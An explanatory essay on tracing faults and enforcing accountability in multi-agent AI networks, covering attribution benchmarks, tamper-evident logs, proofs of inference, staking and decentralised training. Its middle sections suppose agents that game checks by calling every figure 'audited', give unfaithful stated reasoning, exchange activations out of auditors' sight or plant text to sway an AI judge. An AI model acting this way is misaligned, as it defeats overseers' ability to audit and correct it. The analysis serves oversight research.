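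An investor who doubts the 12.5% figure can trace it back. A's record shows that the figure came from D. D's code calculates it correctly from 480 and 540, so the mistake happened earlier. D got the 540 from C, but the filing C read gives 504, so C made the mistake. The investor can find this without understanding any of the neural networks. Splitting up the work helped here, because a single model that read the filing and wrote the report in one pass might have left no intermediate figure to check.

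The investor could trace the error to C only because the log included C's input. If the log had kept B's message "annual report found" but not the document, the investor could not have told whether C had misread the right filing or B had fetched a draft that actually listed 540. Even the full trace shows only that C swapped the digits, not why.

People can also agree on where the wrong figure came from but disagree about who was at fault. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, which here is C's. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If A was instructed to check every figure against the filing, the report could still have been saved until A skipped the check, so by their definition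 A is at fault. The difference is a minor technical point if A and C have the same owner, but it could determine who pays if different firms own them.

Sometimes no single correction would be enough. Suppose B had also found a news story that wrongly gave revenue as $540 million, and A always used the higher figure when two sources disagreed. Correcting only C or only the news story would leave the report wrong. *DCFA* (2026), which proposes a method for attributing failures, deals with joint causes by choosing the correction that would reduce the failure most, but in this example the two corrections tie.

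### How gaps in the record add up

The financial report needed about four handovers between agents, but a large patchwork might need dozens. If each handover is fully recorded with probability 0.95, and the gaps are independent, the probability that all *n* handovers are recorded is

$$P = 0.95^{\,n}$$

The probability of a complete record is 0.81 for four handovers, 0.36 for twenty, and less than 0.01 for a hundred. For a 95% chance of a complete record of twenty handovers, a network would need to record each one with a probability of about 0.997.

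The result depends on the assumption that gaps in the log occur independently. If the logging system instead fails completely in one run out of twenty and works perfectly in the rest, the average handover still has a 0.95 chance of being logged, but 95% of runs have a complete record. Gaps scattered across runs are therefore much worse for tracing than gaps concentrated in a few. A gap is also harmless if the mistake did not pass through the missing handover.

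Separate ownership can make handovers easier to trace, because the sender and the receiver may each keep a log. If each log misses 5% of handovers independently, both miss the same one only 0.25% of the time. The chance of having at least one record of each of twenty handovers then rises from 0.36 with one log to 0.95 with two. When the two logs disagree, an investigator has to work out which one is wrong. A tamper-evident log would show whether someone had changed an entry later, but not whether the entry was accurate when it was written.

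### Who failed, and when?

A complete record is useful only if someone can find the fault in it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The systems were trying to answer practical questions that required tools such as a web browser. An algorithm had assembled all but one of the systems, each for a particular question. The exception was Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. Three experts divided up the logs, marked the agent and step responsible for each failure, and then checked one another's work. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. Before they discussed the difficult cases, the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

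The researchers then asked language models, mainly GPT-4o, to do the same job. Shown the whole log at once, GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time. Guessing at random would have found the agent in 29% of the algorithm-built systems' failures and 12% of Magentic-One's. GPT-4o was better at finding the exact step when it read the log one step at a time, but still succeeded in only 14.2% of cases. In logs of more than 90 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero.

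The agent-level score makes a judge look more accurate than the step-level score does. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a judge gets credit for naming the right agent even when it points to the wrong step. If agent A acts ten times and its seventh action causes the failure, a judge that blames the second action still scores as correct at the agent level. That may be enough to decide whom to complain to, but the agent's owner would not know what to fix.

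The results were better in aggregate. Across all of Magentic-One's failures, each method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. That could help an engineer decide which agent to improve, but it would not help a loan applicant find out what went wrong in her own case.

#### What better records add

Chen and colleagues suspected that the logs were part of the problem. Who&When records what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. They estimated that for at least 21% of its failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from those logs. Their own collection, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three systems, and includes each agent's full input, the results from its tools, and the design of the system. They gave a judge the full record, then took parts of it away:

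| What the judge could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task setup or system | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Step-level accuracy rose a little further, to 33%, when the judge could also rerun the system from a suspected step and see whether a change made a difference. In all these tests the judge was given the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the judge working from the full record found the right step 26% of the time. Disputing a loan decision is closer to this last case, because nobody has a known correct answer to compare the decision with.

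If owners in a decentralised network keep their agents' instructions and inputs private, an investigator would be in roughly the situation shown in the bottom row of the table. Reruns would also be harder, because every owner would have to restore the version of its agent that took part. A company that runs all the agents itself has neither problem.

TraceElephant also allows a rough comparison between multi-agent and single-agent systems. SWE-Agent, which fixes software, is a single agent whose planning and tool use the researchers treated as separate components. With full records, the judge found the right component in 64% of SWE-Agent's failures and the right step in 30%, compared with 67% and 31% for the two multi-agent systems. These small differences mean little, because the tasks differed and SWE-Agent contributed only 44 failures. The results give no sign that dividing work among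 agents makes a fault easier to find than dividing it among the recorded components of one agent. The benefit in the financial report probably came from having intermediate results to inspect, which a single agent can also produce.

#### The best results of 2026

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, improved on the previous best step-level scores on Who&When by 3.45 percentage points for the hand-built system and 4.40 points for the others. Their method traces information backwards from the wrong answer, marking where an error entered, where an agent passed it on, and where an agent corrected it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. From these it selects at most four suspect steps and asks a language model whether repairing each one would have made the run succeed,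 which the model judges from the log without rerunning anything.

The much higher scores on record are misleading. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a run that had succeeded. It includes only runs that the error caused to fail, as *ReCast* (2026) describes, so the cause of each failure was known. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested judges on 311 of these runs, all by an agent that plays text games. Without further training, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 found the faulty step in 59% and 57% of runs. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's own answers found it in at least 99.7%.

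The trained models had learned to rely on where the agent's written reasoning stopped. Because of how the benchmark's creators inserted errors, it stopped after the faulty step in nearly every run. A rule that always picked the last step with any reasoning would have scored 99.7%, regardless of the reasoning's content. When Xu and Gao filled in the later steps with plausible reasoning, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by at most 9.

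Failures that agents produce unaided are a better guide. In AFTraj, another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each identified the first faulty turn in 54.5% of natural failures, though there were only 55 of these. In Aegis, where several agents can be at fault, GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 20.7% of 600 conversations. On a score that gives credit for partly correct answers, it got 50.0%, while a rule that blamed every agent got 49.2%. A dispute procedure that used this score could hardly distinguish an investigation from blaming every agent.

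Excluding the trained models, judges in these 2026 tests found the exact step roughly a quarter to three-fifths of the time when given a good record. The judges did not include the strongest models available by October 2026, which may well do better.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (March 2026) objects to the low scores on the more basic ground that a failure often has several defensible explanations, so a benchmark that accepts only one will mark reasonable answers wrong. When its experiments sampled a model's answer many times and compared the range of answers with the range of expert opinion, models did well. A range of answers is useful to engineers, who can investigate every plausible cause. It is less helpful for accountability, because a court or an insurer usually has to settle on particular parties. If the log supports several answers, a contract or a law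 will have to determine which one counts, perhaps by specifying in advance which agent must check what.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that, until attribution improves, a person remain responsible for any finding about a failure's cause that has serious consequences, because a complete trace can make a wrong explanation look precise. That seems right, but it takes a lot of labour. At 27 minutes per failure, a network with a thousand failures a day would need about 56 investigators working eight-hour days, and experts were still unsure about a good share of cases.

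### When the messages don't show the reasons

Who&When and TraceElephant use agents that communicate in ordinary language and have no incentive to hide anything. Tracing would be harder if the messages poorly reflected what the agents were doing.

#### Stated reasoning

Suppose agent C sends the figure 540 with a note that it "took revenue from the income statement on page 41". C may have done so but misread the number, or it may have taken the figure from a press release and added the reference because reports usually have one. The note is faithful if it describes what produced the figure. An investigator could test it by changing the number on page 41 and running C again. If C still answers 540, the note was wrong.

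Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it had added two numbers did not match how it had actually added them. Tomašev and colleagues also list faithfulness among the open problems in methods for reading a model's reasoning.

Judges rely heavily on an agent's written reasoning. When Xu and Gao removed it from the text-game runs, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 59% to 15%, and the other two off-the-shelf judges did no better. The reasoning in those runs often showed the mistake directly, as when the agent said it was ready to put down a book it had not yet found. If an agent's written reasoning is plausible but false, the judge has a false lead in place of its main evidence.

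#### Private conventions

Agents that adapt to one another could also come to use ordinary words in unusual ways. For example, if D rechecks any figure that C doesn't describe as "audited", and C gets better results when D accepts its figures, C may learn to call every figure "audited". The word would then mean "don't recheck this" to the two agents, but a person reading the log would think the figures had been audited.

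Text can carry signals that a reader would miss even when agents haven't developed a code. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting program on the text-game runs. It examined each step in isolation, so it couldn't detect contradictions between steps, yet it identified the faulty step in all 311 runs. Among the words it relied on most were "already", "so" and "now". The wording that revealed the errors came from how the benchmark's creators had inserted them, so the result doesn't measure private conventions between agents. But another agent could, in principle, respond to such patterns while a human auditor noticed nothing odd.

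Rewording is one way to look for a convention. When Xu and Gao had another model paraphrase the faulty steps, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 barely changed, which suggests that those judges were responding to the meaning. An auditor could also paraphrase messages between agents. If D starts rechecking figures when "audited" becomes "approved by the company's auditors", the word had an effect that its dictionary meaning doesn't explain. But a paraphrase may leave part of a signal in place. Xu and Gao's word-counting program still found the faulty step in 273 of 285 runs after the rewording.

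#### Activations instead of text

Two agents could communicate without words. A language model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and one model could send these directly to another. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI agents can communicate at very high bandwidth and may be copies of the same base model. Both properties would make sending activations attractive, because copies already represent things in the same way and would not have to turn their activations into sentences and back.

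If each fragment of text corresponds to 4,096 numbers, a message 500 fragments long would contain about two million. A reader could have a log of every number and still not understand the message. Çatal and colleagues' agents also exchanged numbers, but their designers had assigned each number to a location on a map. Activations have no such labels, and Lindsey and colleagues' method for interpreting them is often inadequate even within a single model.

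Drexler suggests a more limited check: training another network to extract a particular kind of information from the messages. If that network can recover applicants' postcodes from what the payslip reader sends, the messages contain that information. This would catch some forbidden transfers, but it would not show whether the scoring agent used the postcodes. Drexler also restricts the method to messages that nobody has deliberately made hard to decode.

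A network could require its agents to communicate in text, although this would make them work more slowly. Other participants could enforce that rule on messages between nodes, but an owner who runs several agents inside one node could let them exchange activations there without anyone else seeing.

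## Ledgers, identities and proofs of computation

Requiring agents to communicate in text does little good if their owners can edit the text afterwards. In the financial report example, agent C read $504 million in a company's filing and passed on $540 million. If C's owner kept the only log, the owner could change the logged figure to $504 million after the investor complained, and suspicion would fall on agent D. Advocates of decentralised AI propose ledgers to prevent this. Some also want to use ledgers to identify agents, penalise those that misbehave and control who may build the next AGI.

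### One action, from request to audit

Suppose agents A and C belong to different firms, and A asks C for the revenue figure. To give C an identity, its owner first generates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which goes on the ledger. C signs its reply, "revenue: $540 million", with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone who held C's private key signed exactly those words.

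Agent C's key doesn't show who used it. A thief may have copied the key, or the owner may have replaced C's model. The owner could also register fifty keys and present them as fifty independent agents, which is a Sybil attack. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching a global ID number, a risk category, audit results and a record of past errors to each identity. This would tell A much more about C, but A would have to trust whoever supplied the information.

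C then writes a log entry containing the request, the filing it used, its reply, the time and its signature. The entry shows what C's software was set up to claim at that point. If the software writes a false page reference, the signature covers that too. An entry about one action also does not reveal other actions that the owner never logged, although A's log may reveal them.

The next step links the entries with a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short number of fixed length. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under a good function such as SHA-256. Each new hash combines the previous one with the latest record:

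$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}\,\|\,\text{record}_t)$$

The symbol ‖ means joining two strings end to end. If record 2 holds C's reply and C's owner later changes 540 to 504, h₂ changes, and so do h₃ and every later hash. An auditor who recorded h₃ before the change can recompute the chain, get a different number and know that someone altered one of the first three records. But an owner with the only copy could alter record 2, recompute h₂ and every later hash, and present a chain with no visible break.

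This is why other nodes keep copies. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes how nodes on a blockchain group records into blocks, link the blocks cryptographically and follow a consensus procedure to agree on what comes next. To rewrite C's reply, C's owner would now have to win over or break into enough other nodes to change what the network accepts. The nodes' agreement shows that they hold the same records in the same order. None of them opened the filing, so they may all hold the same wrong figure. Some of Lui's co-authors work at FLock.io, one of the projects the paper surveys, yet the paper concedes that an unalterable record cannot by itself prevent bad behaviour, and adds that participants with weak security can give attackers more ways in.

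Months later, an auditor recomputes the hashes, checks the signatures and confirms that C's key signed the figure 540. The auditor still has to obtain and read the filing to learn that 540 was wrong.

### Did the stated model produce the output?

C's log entry may name an expensive model when its owner actually ran a cheap one. Customers have some reason to worry about this. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites tests in which some companies serving Kimi K2 achieved only 61–72% similarity to a reference version on rough measures of tool use. The cause could be software faults or cheating, but a signature would not have revealed the discrepancy in either case.

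A **zero-knowledge proof** lets a provider prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private parts, such as the model's weights. The provider first commits to the weights by publishing a short fingerprint that fixes them, then rewrites the model's arithmetic as equations over a finite set of numbers. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum, and a procedure called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n rounds of random challenges. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a false claim has almost no chance of passing them all. For functions that are hard to write as equations, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

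*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so that many machines can share the work. It publishes a hash of the values that pass between layers, which ties each layer's proof to the next.

Anyone can check such a proof without trusting the provider or a chip maker, but they have to trust the cryptography and the program that states the claim. That program can be flawed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports, for example, that in a modified version of zkLLM, someone could change the weights and the proof would still pass, because the code did not tie the weights' values to the claim.

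**Re-execution after a challenge.** A provider can instead publish its output and let others who doubt it rerun the model. If a challenger gets a different result, a referee compares the two parties' intermediate results at the midpoint of the computation, then at the midpoint of the half where they first diverge, and so on. In a computation of a million steps, about twenty comparisons narrow the disagreement to one step, which the referee can recompute. The method works as long as at least one of the parties running the model is honest.

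However, honest runs don't always match. Computers round decimals as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the total. That order may depend on the chip and on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to a model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different outputs, even with random sampling switched off.

Their method, Token-DiFR, tolerates such differences. At each point in its answer, a model gives every possible next fragment of text a score, ℓ. The provider adds random noise, g, multiplied by a setting called temperature, T, and picks the fragment with the highest total. The checker uses the same random seed, so it can recompute the totals and measure how far its own choice, a, beats the provider's, b:

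$$\delta = (\ell_a + T g_a) - (\ell_b + T g_b)$$

If they chose the same fragment, δ is zero. In honest runs, δ was zero for more than 98% of fragments. Rounding occasionally makes δ nonzero, while using a different model produces more nonzero values or larger ones. About 300 fragments were enough to distinguish almost perfectly between the original model and a version compressed to 4 bits per weight.

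A revenue figure is only a few fragments long, so this method is better at catching a provider that cheats habitually than at settling one disputed answer. Karvonen and colleagues needed only two fragments when they used fingerprints of the model's activations. But a dishonest provider could pass this check by writing any text it liked, running the correct model over that text and sending the resulting fingerprints. The checker also needs the weights and the input, which a hospital may be unwilling to share.

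**Attested hardware.** Some chips have a protected area designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. At start-up, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A customer can check the signed hash before sending any data. The customer has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the protection.

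That assumption is weaker on an open network than in a commercial data centre, because the person with the most reason to cheat may keep the machine at home. A network that relies on Intel and Nvidia chips for all its proofs also gives those two companies a central role, however many people own its nodes.

### What each method costs

The measured costs differ enormously:

| Method and source of figure | Model's parameters | Cost |
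|---|---:|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of one layer (measured by Xia and colleagues) | 7 billion | 249–341 times the plain computation |
| Zero-knowledge proof of one pass over 2,048 fragments (zkLLM's developers) | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| Zero-knowledge proof of generated text (claim by the company Attestable) | 31 billion | 53 fragments proved per second |
| Re-execution (Karvonen and colleagues) | 8 billion and 30 billion, among others | No extra computation for the provider with Token-DiFR; one pass for the checker |

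*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of speed with attested hardware on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss of only about 1.5% for a 229-billion-parameter model on four newer chips, but that required careful tuning, and with standard software the loss could be 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work at a company called Confidential.ai, and they measured speed without testing whether the protection holds. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's H200 the loss is high for short inputs in small batches, which is how an agent answering a single brief question might use it.

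Zero-knowledge proofs of large models are still slow to produce in published research. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving all 32 layers of the 7-billion-parameter model over 2,048 fragments would take about 25 minutes, although checking a proof usually takes seconds at most. If Attestable's figure is correct, slowness is much less of an objection, but the company published it in a blog post without peer review. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that cuts the provider's work to milliseconds by revealing only the values along a path through the network. However, the method's guarantee depends on what the paper calls "separability assumptions" instead of cryptographic ones.

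As a compromise, Xia and colleagues discuss committing to every computation as it happens but proving only a random sample. Some cheating would then go undetected, so the network would need penalties large enough to compensate.

### How large a stake has to be

Suppose a node earns 10,000 by substituting a cheaper model, keeps the money even if caught, and has a 0.2 chance of being caught. If it deposits a stake S and loses all of it when caught, its expected profit from cheating is 10,000 − 0.2S. Cheating stops paying when

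$$S > \frac{10{,}000}{0.2} = 50{,}000$$

With a stake of 40,000, the node would still expect to gain 2,000. If the network could also recover the 10,000 from nodes it caught, any stake above 40,000 would be enough. Better detection makes a larger difference. A 0.5 chance of detection lowers the original threshold to 20,000, and a reliable proof of every output lowers it to about 10,000. A 0.02 chance raises it to 500,000.

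One stake may also have to cover several offences. If the node cheats on five jobs before anyone finishes checking the first, it gains 50,000 and has a 67% chance of being caught at least once, so the stake would have to exceed about 74,400. A network therefore has to hold stakes until its checks are complete and limit how much work each stake can cover.

Large stakes create problems for honest participants. If one honest job in a thousand led to the wrongful loss of a 50,000 stake, the average cost would be 50 per job, and a node that earned 30 per job would leave. Many small participants could not afford the deposit, although advocates of decentralisation want to include them. The calculation also assumes that the offender wants money. A government or an AGI could accept the loss if it valued another goal more than the stake.

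### Who decides that an output was harmful?

A smart contract is a program run by a ledger's nodes that can automatically confiscate a stake when a proof fails or a deadline passes. But if a bank's agent sends a refused applicant a misleading letter, the contract can confirm only that the letter matches its hash. It cannot determine whether the letter is misleading, so someone has to supply a verdict.

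Oracles, services that put outside information on a ledger, can report facts such as how many parcels a relief agency delivered. A contract can compare several oracles and accept the figure most of them give, but they may all rely on the same faulty database. Oracles have no comparable way to measure whether a letter was misleading.

Chaffer and colleagues suggest paying members of the public to act as jurors. A common scheme rewards jurors who vote with the majority and penalises the rest. This discourages careless voting, but it also pays jurors to predict one another's votes, so one who notices something the others missed may lose money for voting correctly.

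An AI judge could read thousands of letters cheaply, but it would be difficult to run inside an ordinary smart contract, because every node has to get exactly the same result and a language model's output often varies between runs. One node could run the judge and prove that it did so, or several could run it and vote. Either method would show which verdict the model gave, but not whether the verdict was right.

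Even with full records, the AI judge in Chen and colleagues' tests blamed the wrong agent in about a third of failures, and a contract that took a stake after every such finding would punish the wrong agent just as often. The accused agent also writes some of the evidence, and could include text intended to sway the judge. It would be safer to freeze the stake after an AI's finding and let a person hear an appeal before anyone loses money, but the network would then have to decide who chooses that person.

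### Carlson's proposal for AGI

Ledgers have a much larger role in Carlson's *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019). Carlson went through published lists of ways AI might become dangerous and chose measures to block each one, arriving at eleven "axioms".

Developers would obtain AGI technology under licences traded in a market rather than issued by a state. The ledger would store an AGI's ethics and a moral rule against force and fraud. A control structure inside the AGI would put these values above its other aims. Important components would carry unique codes and a machine-readable record of their correct configuration. The ledger would help verify the identity of anyone who used these components, and smart contracts, decentralised applications and an audit trail would govern their use. People could petition to deny resources to an AGI that misbehaved.

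Carlson also asks what would go wrong without each measure. Without component codes, for example, investigators could not tell from the audit trail which part had failed. This helps show how the measures depend on one another, but it doesn't establish that all eleven are enough. Carlson calls them "necessary and sufficient" while acknowledging that a formal proof may not be possible.

A ledger could preserve the ethical rules unchanged for decades, but whether an AGI obeyed them would depend on its control structure. Carlson describes the preferred version, in which every action follows logically from stated values, as an ideal. Attested hardware could show that the AGI had loaded software containing the rules, but not that a neural network in the same system acted on them.

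The moral rule would be even harder to enforce. Carlson defines moral transactions as voluntary ones, but a signature shows only that the holder of someone's key agreed to a transaction, not that the person understood it. Carlson concedes that the rule may not protect people from an exceptionally persuasive AGI, which could gain control of resources through trades that everyone had accepted.

Carlson admits that the axioms alone don't seem to solve the problem of one AGI dominating all others. Carlson suggests locking the technology for each new generation of AGIs in the ledger and requiring many existing AGIs, perhaps 500, to agree before anyone can use it. Carlson compares this to the checkpoints in cell division, which block the next stage until the cell passes certain tests.

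Such a lock could protect a component that existed only in encrypted form, but it would not stop anyone from inventing the same component independently. In Carlson's own historical examples, Leibniz developed calculus about ten years after Newton, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States.

The vote would also be much less protective if the AGIs shared faults. If each of the 500 independently had a 10% chance of approving a dangerous successor, a two-thirds majority in favour would be extraordinarily unlikely. If they were all copies of one model and always made the same decision, the chance would be 10%.

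### A registry for AI agents

Chaffer and colleagues propose ETHOS, a framework for AI agents in general. A global registry would put each agent into one of four risk categories, from minimal to unacceptable, and ban those in the last. Agents that passed tests for bias, privacy or transparency would receive certificates as non-transferable tokens. Oracles would report on the agents' conduct, and validators would put up stakes when they checked those reports. If an agent fell below a benchmark, a smart contract could revoke its certificate, fine its owner or freeze its deployment. Participants would vote on the benchmarks.

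Some certificates could rest on a proof. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove that a committed model achieves a claimed result on inputs an auditor chooses. For a 13-billion-parameter model and one 512-token input, proving the operations it covers took 131 seconds. Such a proof could confirm a test score, but people would still have to decide whether the test measured bias well.

ETHOS would be easiest to enforce where an agent needs something that other people control. If a marketplace accepted only certified agents, an agent that lost its certificate would immediately lose its customers there. But an agent built on open weights could keep running on its owner's computer, and the developer of a banned surveillance agent could choose not to register it. The proposal also includes two measures that would need legislation and courts: compulsory insurance for high-risk agents and, more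 tentatively, a limited legal status under which agents could be liable for damage.

Chaffer and colleagues give the example of an agent managing disaster relief that neglects remote communities and sends supplies mainly to large cities because they are cheaper to reach. A good log would show every delivery, but it would not settle whether the policy was unfair or was a reasonable way to help as many people as possible with limited transport. Jurors would have to decide that, and a smart contract could then impose any penalty. Chaffer and colleagues say that the framework has had no empirical validation and that some of its parts may be incompatible. Two of the paper's five authors belong to Gemach DAO, a blockchain organisation.

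### Public logs and private data

One such incompatibility concerns privacy. The ETHOS audit trail would store an agent's raw inputs in permanent blocks, and Chaffer and colleagues include medical records among their examples. Elsewhere they say that the framework respects the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, on data minimisation. The GDPR also gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased, which is difficult to reconcile with permanent copies on many nodes. Encryption helps only while the key stays secret, because nobody can recall the copies if the key leaks.

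A better design would keep the records off the ledger and publish only their hashes. But if a bank publishes the hash of a loan score between 0.00 and 1.00, anyone can hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. The bank can prevent this by appending a long random number to the score before hashing it, and keeping that number secret. An observer may still learn something from the timing of the ledger entries and the parties involved, for example if a patient's agent contacts a cancer clinic every three weeks.

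Deleting the original record protects the patient but leaves an auditor with nothing to compare its hash with. Keeping the record for authorised investigators avoids that problem, but someone has to control access. Zero-knowledge proofs can confirm particular facts, such as whether an applicant's income exceeded a limit, without revealing the record, but they are much less useful to an investigator who doesn't yet know which facts to check.

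### Proof and explanation

Suppose the bank in the loan example proves that the model it committed to gave the applicant a score of 0.46. She can now rule out that a clerk changed the score or that the bank used a cheaper model, but she still doesn't know why she scored 0.46. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the intermediate values that researchers would need to look for the reason.

The bank could tell her a little more with a second proof, showing that the same model gives a score of 0.53 to an application identical to hers except for larger savings. She would learn that larger savings would have got her the loan, and the bank would not have to reveal its weights. But she would not learn how the model used the savings figure.

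To find that out, someone would have to examine the model itself or use a system whose reasoning people can read. If the bank used Probabilistic Logic Networks, a proof could confirm that the printed chain of reasoning produced the decision, but the proof would be just as valid if that chain had left out her savings.

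## Training one model on many owners' machines

So far, companies with large data centres have trained the leading AI models. Members of a decentralised network would instead use their own machines to train a model together over the internet. This could reduce a few companies' control over AI and let outsiders observe the training, but it could also make large training runs harder for governments to detect.

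### Why ordinary training needs fast links

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. After each batch of text, the training software calculates a small correction for every parameter. The list of corrections is called the gradient. In a large run, many machines each hold a copy of the model and work on different text. They average their gradients after every step, so the copies stay identical.

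That averaging involves enormous transfers. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a gradient at 16 bits per parameter takes up 140 gigabytes. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, one machine would need about three hours to send it:

$$\frac{70\times10^{9}\times 16\ \text{bits}}{100\times10^{6}\ \text{bits per second}} = 11{,}200\ \text{seconds} \approx 3.1\ \text{hours}$$

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) contrast such delays with training in a data centre, where links carry hundreds of gigabits per second and each step takes under a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

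### Sending less, and less often

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, had each machine, or cluster of machines, train alone for hundreds of steps before it communicated. All the copies start a round with the same parameters, θ. Copy *i* takes *H* steps on its own share of the data, arrives at new parameters θᵢ, and sends the difference. The network then averages the differences from all *k* copies:

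$$\Delta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\theta-\theta_i)$$

An "outer" step uses this average to update θ, with momentum carried over from earlier rounds. Every copy then starts the next round from the new θ.

Later versions also compress the differences. At 4 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model's update shrinks to 35 gigabytes, which takes about 47 minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. Sending one every 500 steps averages 5.6 seconds per step, 2,000 times less than before. The machine also has to receive the combined result, but it can do some of this while it keeps training.

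The copies drift apart between rounds, so their average may be worse than any single copy would have been. This did little harm in Douillard and colleagues' tests. With eight copies and *H* = 500, their model predicted text slightly better than one that used the same amount of computing and synchronised at every step. But the largest model they tried had only 400 million parameters.

Adding copies makes the drift worse. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5, and that at the same rate 10,000 copies would need six times the computing of a centralised run. Larger models seem to be less affected. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 404* that Google researchers found that DiLoCo, when well tuned, scales better than ordinary data-parallel training.

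DiLoCo also requires every participant to have enough memory for the whole model, which rules out most home computers. Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, instead splits the model into consecutive stages. One machine runs the first few layers and passes its activations to a machine that holds the next few. Pluralis compresses the data sent between stages about a hundredfold so that home internet connections can carry it.

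### The largest runs so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run that anyone could join. It compares the resulting model with two earlier ones whose organisers admitted only approved partners. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
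| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 nodes, approved partners | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved partners | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, open to anyone | 67.1% on MMLU |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 nodes, open to anyone | Training error close to a centralised run's |

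Covenant's participants sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in an update, at 2 bits each, and carried the rest over to later rounds. This made updates more than 146 times smaller. Participants spent about 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of computing, whereas INTELLECT-1, which trained a much smaller model, needed 8.3 minutes of communication for every 38 minutes of computing.

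On MMLU, Covenant-72B slightly beat Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. That is an achievement for strangers working over the internet, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and the leading companies' models have improved a lot since. The chat version did better than a similar centralised model, K2-Chat, at following instructions (64.7% against 45.5%) and worse at school mathematics problems (63.9% against 79.0%). Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version offline, outside the open run.

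"Open to anyone" also needs some qualification, because Covenant expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which few individuals own. Pluralis came closer to the popular idea of decentralised training, since most of its contributors used consumer graphics cards. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days, but the run still processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing as a centralised run.

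Many people supplied the hardware for both runs, but a company still made the important choices in each, so neither was decentralised in the strict sense, which requires that no party can decide alone. When Covenant's progress slowed late in training, its developers changed the size of the outer step. Pluralis used a single gatekeeper program to admit machines and assign them to stages, and it hosted the services that saved and monitored the model.

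In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, about 1,000 times fewer than the largest frontier models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B still falls within that range, at about 4.8 × 10²³ operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token.

### What outsiders can inspect

Covenant discloses far more than a closed developer does. Lidin and colleagues describe the training data, mostly from a public collection of web text, and have released the final model and checkpoints (copies saved during training). Participants could download one another's updates, and a blockchain recorded which identities took part. A researcher who finds that the finished model treats market traders unfairly could test earlier checkpoints to see when the unfairness began.

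She would have much more trouble finding out who caused it. Each accepted update summarised training on about 12 million tokens, so the whole run contained roughly 93,000 updates, and the network averaged up to 20 of them at a time. The record may show who sent each update, but not which updates taught the model to distrust traders. To test a suspect, she would have to go back to a checkpoint and retrain without that participant's updates, which could be very expensive.

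The number of participants is uncertain. Lidin and colleagues counted 70 identities and call this a minimum, because an identity can change hands. But one party can register several identities, so the true number could be lower.

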